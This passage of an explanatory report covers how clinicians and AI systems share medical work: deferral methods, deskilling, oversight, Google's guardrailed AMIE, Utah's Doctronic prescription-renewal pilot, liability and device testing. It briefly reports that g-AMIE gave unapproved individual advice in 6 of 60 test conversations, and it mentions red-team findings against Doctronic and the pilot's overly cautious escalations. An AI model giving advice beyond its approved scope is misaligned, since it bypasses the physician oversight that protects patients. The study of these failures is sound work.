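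Researchers soon applied the idea to treatment. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) describes a program that could choose an antibiotic or defer to the doctor. When it deferred, it received the reward for the doctor's choice plus a small bonus. Adjusting the bonus changed how often it deferred. Once it deferred more than 40% of cases, its advantage over doctors on the remaining cases grew, because it had learned to choose in the cases where doctors chose worst.

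Deferring can require a lot of human work. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, a program used medical records to identify patients with other serious illnesses. To raise its F1 score, which combines the share of ill patients it finds with the share of its positive results that are correct, from 0.70 to 0.82, the program had to leave about half of the patients to people.

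### CoDoC

Hospitals often buy diagnostic software that they cannot retrain. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) designed CoDoC for this situation and described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2023. CoDoC uses only the diagnostic program's confidence score, a number for how strongly the program's analysis points to disease.

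To train CoDoC, the researchers need past cases with the score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. They estimate how often the program and the clinicians are right at each score, then find the range of scores where clinicians do better. CoDoC defers new cases in that range to clinicians. Because a hospital may have only a few dozen confirmed cancers, the researchers smooth these estimates so that one unusual patient does not shift the range.

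The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC let the program handle most cases alone and sent the rest through the usual double reading. The researchers report 66% less work for readers and 25% fewer false positives, with the same cancer detection. The workload figure matches the fall in average readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7, but specificity (the share of healthy women whom the system correctly clears) rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, which implies only about a fifth fewer false positives.

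CoDoC also helped three of five commercial programs that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, reducing false positives by 5–15%. It did not help the two best programs. To find out why, the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases and allowing it up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even then, it barely improved on those two programs. Their confidence scores did not identify enough cases in which radiologists did better, so deferring cases based on those scores could add almost no benefit. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying radiologists to review deferred cases.

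*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system that grades liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising advanced scarring and the model was better at early scarring. A program that chose between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7–92.0%. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports a prospective study of live screening in which software identified low-risk mammograms that did not need a double reading. Readers had less work and the screening programme found more cancers.

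### Whether people do as well on deferred cases

CoDoC's results come from simulated workflows. The researchers looked up what clinicians had decided when reading the full mix of cases, and assumed they would decide the same way if they saw only the deferred ones. Most research on deferral relies on this assumption.

It can fail because a case that is difficult for the machine is often difficult for the clinician too. Suppose the clinician in the worked example is right 95% of the time overall but only 91% of the time on blurred images. Her expected loss on a blurred image is 11, made up of 9 for errors and 2 for the review. If the machine is still right 93% of the time on these images, its expected loss is 7, so it should keep them. CoDoC partly deals with this by estimating clinicians' accuracy separately at each confidence score.

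Estimates from old records can't show how people change when a machine selects their cases. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) first examined which cases get deferred. In a set of chest X-rays, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. Three deferral methods, each set to pass about a tenth of all images to a radiologist, deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. If 1,000 new images had the same mix, about 32 would show a collapsed lung, and the radiologist would receive 12 to 15 of them among 100 deferred images. The condition would be about four times as common in those 100 images as in the full 1,000.

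Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to classify 150 deferred images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Some participants saw equal numbers of each kind, while others saw mostly one kind. Those with the unbalanced set did worse on the more common kind, whichever it was. The researchers tentatively suggest that people expect a reasonable mix of answers, so they start to doubt themselves after a long run of smooth galaxies.

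Radiologists know much more about X-rays than these participants knew about galaxies, and they expect most images to be normal, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in a hospital. But the experiment shows that the choice of which cases to defer can change the accuracy of the person who receives them. Telling clinicians what mix of cases to expect might help, which would be easy to test.

A clinician's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists at mammography workshops, in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In the worked example, if the clinician's accuracy fell from 95% to just 93%, her expected loss would be 9, including 2 for the review, and a machine that is right 93% of the time should stop deferring to her.

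Mou and colleagues built a system that uses an expert's recent record of right and wrong answers to decide whether to defer the next case to that expert. It outperformed methods that ignore changes over time, but the experts were simulated. In a clinic, the system would receive feedback on a radiologist's accuracy only for the cases it sent her, and perhaps only after a biopsy weeks later, too late to adjust for her fatigue that morning. A hospital could more easily estimate fatigue from the time of day or the number of cases she has already read.

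### Whether clinicians lose skill

If Bainbridge is right, people who work with automation will get worse at working without it. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible polyps on the screen. Doctors measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer).

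*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share of examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower once the centres had introduced AI.

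This is an important warning, but the study was retrospective and had no comparison group. Detection might have fallen for some other reason during those months, or the patients whom doctors still examined without AI may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the adjustment missed.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

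| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their performance without AI was about the same at the end as at the beginning. The experienced doctors' performance did not change significantly at any stage.

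The trial is inconclusive. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval ran from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is not much smaller than the fall in the Polish study. Three of the inexperienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage.

The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they performed the unaided examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking polyps, a habit that might carry over to the next unaided examination. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the AI, since it did not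 improve their results, and so lost no skill from using it.

Hospitals that use AI every day are in the same situation as those in Poland. If the software fails, their doctors will have been using it the day before, and a skill that returns after several months without AI will not help the patients they treat that day.

Doctors who learn with AI from the start may be affected differently. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the independent work of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI had better results. This suggests that AI can teach beginners where to look, although six people are too few to separate the effect of the training from individual talent.

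Taking over from the machine is harder for people who wear insulin pumps, because they have no colleague to help. Farrington and colleagues interviewed clinicians in England, who worried that users would forget how to inject insulin, treat low glucose and respond to ketones, the acids that cause ketoacidosis. One physician asked whether families would lose these skills so that "if things go wrong, they don't know what to do". A dietician had seen participants in earlier trials become less careful because they expected the system to correct their mistakes. An obstetrician feared that some users would not notice if their pump was going completely wrong.

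These interviews took place in 2017 and 2018, before most of the clinicians had any direct experience with closed-loop systems, so they record expectations and do not show that users lose skill. Such a loss would be serious because a pump delivers only fast-acting insulin, and when it fails the wearer has a few hours to recognise the problem and start injecting. Wearers can prepare by keeping an insulin pen and written doses at home and by practising the switch to injections with their nurse once or twice a year, while the pump is working.

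## Supervision, authority and responsibility

A person who wears an insulin pump at home usually supervises it alone. A hospital or pharmacy assigns supervision to a member of staff and has to decide when that person should act.

| Form of supervision | When the person acts | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval ("in the loop") | Before each action | A doctor signs each renewal that a program drafts | Errors she does not recognise |
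| Live monitoring ("on the loop") | During the action | An anaesthetist watches a vasopressor pump and can stop it | Errors that do harm before she can react |
| Later review | After the action | A physician reads a sample of last month's renewals | Errors outside the sample |

Reviewing a decision later protects the patient concerned only when harm develops slowly. A physician who finds a mistaken prescription renewal the next day can phone the patient before he has taken many tablets, but finding a mistaken vasopressor dose that late can only help later patients.

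### Authority, ability and liability

Authority to intervene is permission to stop or change what a machine does. The ability to intervene means having the information, time, skill and working controls to do so. Liability is the legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying compensation.

A person can have the authority to intervene in an automated system, the ability to do so, or liability for the outcome without having the other two. A night nurse may have authority to stop all the infusion pumps on her ward but be unable to if she is with another patient when one goes wrong. A technician who can switch the pumps off remotely may have no authority to change anyone's treatment. A doctor may be liable for prescription renewals that a program issued overnight in her name, although she never had a chance to read them.

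### The argument for a clinician in the loop

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). Practice mostly follows this advice. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), which draws on interviews with 20 developers, implementers and users, describes AI agents in healthcare as working under near-total human oversight.

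The argument that this makes a system safe has four premises. When the machine makes a harmful error,

1. the supervisor sees it,
2. she has time to act before it harms the patient,
3. she has the authority to act,
4. her action improves the outcome.

The supervisor prevents a harmful error only if all four conditions hold for that error. If each condition holds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have held, the supervisor prevents about 66% of harmful errors (0.9⁴), and the rest reach the patient.

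Experiments on automation bias showed that supervisors often miss errors. A supervisor may also lack the information that would reveal an error. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a doctor can miss when renewing a prescription from pharmacy records alone. A full health record might show that the patient is pregnant, that her kidneys are failing or that a hospital stopped the drug last week. If the doctor has only the same pharmacy records as the machine, she can check its reasoning but can't discover what the records leave out.

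The time a supervisor has for each machine depends partly on how many she supervises. Suppose each of the nurse's 12 pumps sounds an alarm about once every four hours, and each alarm takes five minutes to resolve. While she deals with one, at least one of the other 11 has about a 20% chance of sounding. With four pumps, the chance would be about 6%. A hospital that saves money by giving her more pumps therefore weakens her supervision, even if her authority and the machines stay the same.

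Authority is the easiest of the four to provide, because an employer can grant it in writing. People may still hesitate to use it. A nurse whose manager questions every override will probably override less often, including when she is right.

For the supervisor to improve outcomes overall, she must also leave the machine's good decisions alone. Google has tested this directly.

### Guardrailed AMIE

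AMIE is Google's experimental system for diagnostic conversations. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted it into guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), in which a physician must approve any individualized advice before the patient receives it. g-AMIE takes the patient's history without anyone watching, but it cannot issue a diagnosis or treatment plan alone, so it is not an autonomous medical system.

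The system has three parts, all built on the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash. A dialogue agent asks about symptoms and history, lists possible diagnoses and asks further questions to choose between them. It then summarises the patient's account and invites corrections. A guardrail agent checks each reply before the patient sees it, and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient. After the conversation, a third agent writes a medical note and drafts a message to the patient.

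The physician receives the note and the message in an interface that the researchers designed with ten doctors. She can read the whole conversation, edit both texts, and then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. She works after the conversation has ended, so she does not need to be available while the patient is talking.

The researchers tested the design in 60 scenarios, using actors who played patients by text. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once with an early-career primary-care physician. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice. Experienced physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who had taken the history, and independent physicians rated the results.

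| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice during the conversation | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Supervisor sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters favoured the overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Supervisor's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

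Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The actors also preferred talking to g-AMIE.

The last row of the table counts against the claim that review improves the outcome. The supervisors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Edits helped more often when a clinician had written the draft, which fits the earlier calculation in which a reviewer adds less as the first decision-maker gets better. Raters judged the supervisor's decision favourably in only half of the g-AMIE cases.

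The supervisors' edits may have done less harm than the lower ratings suggest. Supervisors often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for example by cutting its reasons for the list of diagnoses, and some lower ratings may reflect the missing text rather than a worse decision for the patient. The supervisors were also reviewing imaginary patients through an unfamiliar interface. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians, who are not normally barred from giving advice while taking a patient's history.

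Raters also found that the guardrail had failed in 6 of the 60 conversations, in which g-AMIE gave individual advice, usually once, before any physician had seen the case. A design that relies on physician approval has to prevent unapproved advice from reaching the patient.

### The case for acting without review

Some tasks, such as dosing by an insulin or vasopressor pump, happen too fast for a person to approve each decision. Reviewing slower tasks can still do harm if the reviewer makes more decisions worse than better, or if patients go untreated while they wait for the review.

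The main argument for automatic prescription renewal is that it reduces delay. The memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that links about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking medicines as prescribed. It also cites a 2023 figure that 22.1% of adults in Utah had no primary-care provider. Someone who runs out of blood-pressure tablets and cannot get an appointment for weeks faces a risk that a safety comparison should include. But patients stop taking medicines for many reasons, such as cost and side effects, so the estimate does not show how many lives faster renewals would save.

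Opponents dispute that renewing a prescription is a routine task. The editorial *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* accepts that evidence may support supervised AI in some workflows but finds no justification for autonomous prescribing. It describes medication use as a continuous process that includes monitoring the patient, changing treatment and stopping drugs that are no longer needed. On this view, a program that checks only whether to continue a drug could do that task well and still leave the patient on a drug that a doctor would have replaced.

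The disagreement is therefore about whether designers can separate renewal from the rest of care. Separating them is safer when the patient's condition is stable, mistakes cause harm slowly, and the machine can recognise cases that do not fit. Someone else must also see the patient often enough to reconsider the treatment.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing this with Doctronic, whose software talks to patients about their health. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, and it can be extended once by up to a year. The service opened in January 2026.

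A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine.
2. The software checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

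Doctronic's software cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. According to Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 192 drugs are eligible, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of the company's physicians.

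The contract withdraws human review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes phase 1 of the plan as the first 250 renewals for each class of drug, but the contract counts 250 patients in total. If each of those patients renewed one drug, physicians would have an average of 1.3 cases for each of the 192 drugs and could learn almost nothing about most of them.

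Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250 in phase 1, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. In phase 3, most errors would fall outside the sample. Suppose the software issued 10,000 renewals in a month and 10 of them were dangerous. A 5% sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one dangerous renewal, and a 10% sample would have a 65% chance.

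#### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information for the rest. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. For every 100 requests, that gives:

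| Software's decision | Physician's judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Renewal appropriate | 65.5 |
| Renew | More information needed | 6.5 |
| Escalate | Escalation appropriate | 19.3 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 8.7 |

In every 100 requests, the physician wanted to look further into between six and seven renewals that the software would have issued without prior review. A second physician examined those cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. However, if only disputed renewals received a second opinion, the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. A fairer test would also have a second physician review some of the renewals that the first had approved.

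The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software about as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but the reviewers were physicians who work with Doctronic, and they judged each case on the information its software had gathered. They and the software could all have agreed about a patient without knowing that the patient's kidneys were failing. Fierce Healthcare also notes that the sample was small.

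The state welcomed how readily the software referred requests to physicians and was in no hurry to change this. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. This would spare some patients a needless referral, but the software would also issue more renewals that should have gone to a physician, unless it can distinguish needless referrals from necessary ones.

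#### The medical board's objection

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. Its members argued that each refill requires a clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. They added that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

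The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. They said they would not start phase 2 until the software had shown consistent safety in phase 1. They also criticised the board members for agreeing on their letter outside a public meeting.

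The reply is a good reason to continue phase 1, in which a physician reads everything, but it does less to answer the board's concern about what happens once that review ends. The contract's review plan lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no score that the software must reach before that review ends. The board has expertise but not the authority to end the agreement. It could recommend suspension, but it only advises the department, while the state's AI office can end the agreement at any time.

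#### What the state changed

In May, the office considered whether the software should have access to patients' health records. It decided against strictly requiring this access because that would exclude people who have no regular doctor or whose records other systems cannot read. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they decline.

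The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy defended Doctronic's renewal of prescriptions without a full record by arguing that emergency doctors, telehealth services and busy clinics often do the same. Pharmacists in Utah can also supply an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file. But the office conceded that those settings have ways to compensate, such as a physical examination or a pharmacist who knows the patient, and that missing information matters most in the long-term care that Doctronic provides.

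The office also relied on the list of eligible drugs, which it said excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the same memorandum's proposals for four drugs on the original list. The office wanted Doctronic to have a recent blood test on file for chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and current laboratory results before long-term renewals of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list.

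About three months into the pilot, Utah's page on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. An outside team that tried to make the software misbehave had found weaknesses, though the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy thought them unlikely to harm ordinary users. About seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase 1, according to Fierce Healthcare. By then the state had begun an independent review and set up a working group with the medical board. The state's slides list the removal of one drug, stronger requirements on health records and new terms to clarify liability.

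### Who answers for harm

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described what she called the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure even with little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and its crew lost control. Public accounts blamed the pilots much more than the automation, which had left them with a confusing emergency and little practice at handling it.

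An anaesthetist who takes over from a failing vasopressor pump could be blamed for a failure that others helped cause. If the alarm leaves her 90 seconds and she needs 120, an inquiry may record that she responded too late. The roles of the designers who chose the alarm delay and the hospital that gave her two patients would be less obvious.

*Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache et al., 2026) reports interviews with German healthcare professionals about AI agents. It uses the term "delegated agency" for the pattern they described, in which the machine takes over selected tasks while professionals keep varying degrees of oversight and responsibility. Participants thought that AI could reduce routine administration but create new work in supervising it, verifying its output and handling exceptions. These are expectations rather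 than measurements of workload. If they are right, a hospital that counts only the hours saved will make staff responsible for checks they don't have time to do.

Utah's contract partly avoids this problem. The state agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that she left to the software, as long as she had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Doctronic is fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service. The contract also preserves an injured patient's right to sue, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the state's AI office and licensing division that arise from its work.

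Doctronic's terms of service, however, stated that the company could not be liable for medical malpractice and that using the service created no doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said the disclaimer raised concerns about accountability. She also criticised the lack of a plan for an independent evaluation, which the state has since begun.

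The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed with much of this. It concluded that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement, and proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. Clearer terms would remove one obstacle to a claim, but a patient would still have to persuade a court that the company owed her the same duty as a doctor. Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not settled the question, mostly because nobody had brought it before them. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, which could help pay a successful claim but does not establish when the company is liable.

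Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an approved tool without the same scrutiny. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once it has shown the system is safe. A good record with blood-pressure tablets would be weak evidence that the system is safe with insulin, which can cause dangerously low glucose within hours.

### Rules on human oversight

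Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

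Together, these articles cover both supervisors' authority and their ability. They do not require a person to approve every action, because oversight has to suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy. They also set no minimum for how many errors supervisors must catch, so a manufacturer could provide a clear display and a stop button to supervisors who seldom notice a mistake.

The duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

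In the United States, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a non-binding framework for AI agents in clinical work on 13 October 2026. The National Law Review quotes its central principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Under the framework, an organisation first identifies the clinical function the AI performs, then examines the evidence that the AI can perform it and the consequences if it fails. On that basis, the organisation decides what the AI may do and how closely people must supervise it, and revisits those decisions as evidence accumulates. Responsibility for harm depends on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent them.

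Utah's phases follow a similar idea, but no pass mark is stated, so it is unclear when the software will qualify for more authority. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) criticises the state's approach as a flawed regulatory playbook. According to TechTarget, he wants a licensing system for AI, with common standards for when it is ready to practise. Utah is also considering licensing, and one of the models in its slides combines an FDA evaluation with a "digital residency" under state monitoring.

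The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the pilot.

### A hard case: a renewal nobody read

Suppose a program like Doctronic's has reached phase 3. A 68-year-old woman asks it to renew her chlorthalidone, which can lower blood potassium. She feels well and reports no new illness, so the program renews the prescription for 90 days. A week earlier, a hospital blood test had shown her potassium was low, but she did not know the result and the program did not have it. The monthly sample does not include her case. Three weeks later, she collapses with an abnormal heart rhythm.

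Under the AMA's criteria, the physician named on the prescription bears little responsibility, because she did not know about the case and had no practical chance to prevent the harm. The pharmacist had the authority to refer the renewal to a physician, but nothing in the pharmacy's file gave him a reason to. The hospital knew about the low potassium and could have told the patient, so it bears some responsibility if it did not.

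The company bears more responsibility than the physician or the pharmacist because it designed the questions and could have refused to renew a diuretic without a recent blood test. It would bear even more if the state had ordered that safeguard and the company had failed to add it. If regulators had known of the risk and never required the safeguard, they would share the responsibility, regardless of who had to pay under the contract.

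A court would not necessarily divide the blame this way. Her lawyers might well begin with the physician, whose name is on the prescription.

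## Testing the machine with hazard analysis, simulation and virtual patients

Developers can find many of a machine's faults before it treats anyone. They first list what could go wrong, then test the machine on simulated patients and, for some devices, on animals. Software that works in hospital records needs a simulated record instead.

### Hazard analysis

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a false pressure reading. Its risk depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, requires manufacturers to list the hazards, estimate each risk, add controls and check that they work. Manufacturers must also keep the list up to date once the device is on sale.

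In its 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices, the FDA groups hazards by whether they come from the patient, the device or the user. For a pump that controls blood pressure, a small part of the list might look like this:

| Source | What could go wrong | Control | Test of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Another drug relaxes the blood vessels, so pressure falls faster than the pump expects | Alarm if pressure stays low | Simulate a sudden change in the patient's response |
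| Device | An air bubble in the catheter distorts the reading | Signal check and fallback mode | Feed a distorted signal to the pump |
| User | A nurse loads a syringe of double strength without changing the setting | Barcode check | Watch nurses change syringes in realistic conditions |

Some hazards arise because the machine does its job well. If a patient is bleeding internally, the pump may hold blood pressure at the target by giving more and more drug. The monitor's low-pressure alarm then never sounds, and the anaesthetist misses the warning she would have had from raising the dose herself. The FDA therefore recommends that the device display current and past doses, with alarms where necessary.

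Developers can also introduce a hazard by copying a sound clinical rule. Suppose a trial found it safe for nurses to adjust an infusion once an hour according to a table. A controller that applies the same table every five minutes may raise the dose several times before the first increase has taken effect. The FDA asks manufacturers to identify differences between how researchers tested a rule and how the device applies it.

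To test software that recommends treatments, researchers need to define hazards in a form that a computer can search for. A hazard can be defined as a patient's condition combined with an action that is dangerous in that condition, such as giving a large volume of fluid to someone whose body already holds too much. In their 2022 study of the AI Clinician, Festor and colleagues searched for such combinations in both the system's recommendations and doctors' decisions. Some of the doctors' "hazardous" choices may have been right for the patient, because the doctors may have had good reasons that the records did not contain.

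### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. It begins with a claim and divides it into smaller claims that someone can test. For the blood-pressure pump, the main claim might be that it is safe for adults under general anaesthesia who have a catheter in an artery and an anaesthetist in the room. Three of the supporting claims could be:

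- The pump keeps pressure within safe limits in patients who respond strongly or weakly to the drug (evidence from simulations).
- It detects a lost signal within ten seconds (evidence from bench tests).
- An anaesthetist can take over before the patient comes to harm (evidence from tests with users).

The pump's stated use determines which evidence is relevant. The same tests would not support using it in a helicopter, where vibration may disturb the signal and a medic may have several patients.

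The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that many people had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that this had undermined its safety case. A reviewer of a medical safety case should therefore look for hazards it omits as well as check the evidence for those it lists.

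### The FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices

The FDA recommends that manufacturers follow IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for developing closed-loop controllers. The agency's guidance is not binding, so manufacturers can take another approach if it meets the legal requirements.

The guidance covers how much treatment a device may deliver. Manufacturers should consider limits on:

- the highest and lowest rate of delivery
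- the total delivered over time, including any drug that has not yet taken effect
- how quickly the rate can change
- how far the controlled variable may go past its target.

A device that mixes anaesthetic gases should never supply less than 21% oxygen, the proportion in ordinary air. This limit protects the patient even if the algorithm calculates a lower figure.

The FDA also asks manufacturers to allow for the user's reaction time when designing a fallback mode, and to make sure the mode does not obstruct a manual takeover. The device should show the user how much drug it has given and why it changed mode.

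Manufacturers must then verify that the device meets its specifications and validate that those specifications meet users' needs. A pump might pass verification by detecting a lost signal within the specified two minutes, then fail validation because two minutes is too long for the patient.

The FDA wants these tests to cover foreseeable worst cases, such as a patient who is unusually sensitive to the drug while the sensor signal is noisy. Its guidance gives no specific recommendations for machine learning. Manufacturers should describe the model, how they trained it and whether the data represent the intended patients, and the FDA asks them to discuss their test plans with the agency.

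The device can be tested in several ways before it reaches patients. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* (Avital, Snider and colleagues, 2022) describes the strengths and limits of each.

| Test | What is real | What it adds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely virtual | Nothing physical | Thousands of scenarios at little cost | Misses hardware faults and anything the model omits |
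| Hardware-in-the-loop | The device | Real delays and equipment failures | The patient is still simulated |
| Animal | The device and a living body | Physiology that nobody modelled | Animals differ from people |
| Human volunteer | The device and a human body | Human responses | Researchers cannot ethically make volunteers very ill |

In a hardware-in-the-loop test of the blood-pressure pump, the real pump would push liquid into a measuring instrument. A computer would calculate how that dose would change a simulated patient's pressure and send a matching signal to the pump's sensor input. The test could reveal that the pump takes 40 seconds to start at very low rates, which a purely virtual test would miss if its model assumed instant delivery. The test equipment also adds delays, so the FDA asks manufacturers to measure them and account for them in the results.

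### How virtual patients work

An in silico trial tests a medical system on simulated patients. Each virtual patient is a set of equations describing how the body responds to treatment, with parameters that differ between patients. For diabetes, the equations describe how glucose enters the blood from food and the liver, how injected insulin reaches the blood, and how strongly that insulin lowers glucose.

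A simple model of blood pressure shows why a developer needs many virtual patients. Suppose the target is 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) and a controller raises the dose by one unit for every 5 mmHg that the pressure is too low. Let *s* be the rise in pressure that one unit of drug causes. After each adjustment,

new error = (1 − *s*/5) × old error

A patient for whom *s* is 5 reaches the target immediately. If *s* is greater than 10, each correction overshoots the target by more than the previous error. The table shows three virtual patients who all start at 55 mmHg.

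| Virtual patient | Start | After 1 adjustment | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak response (*s* = 1) | 55 | 57 | 58.6 | 59.9 |
| Average response (*s* = 5) | 55 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Strong response (*s* = 12) | 55 | 79 | 45.4 | 92.4 |

A developer who tested only the average patient would think the controller was perfect. Averaging the three patients' results would also mislead her, because their mean pressure after the first adjustment is 67, close to the target, even though one patient's pressure has begun to swing dangerously.

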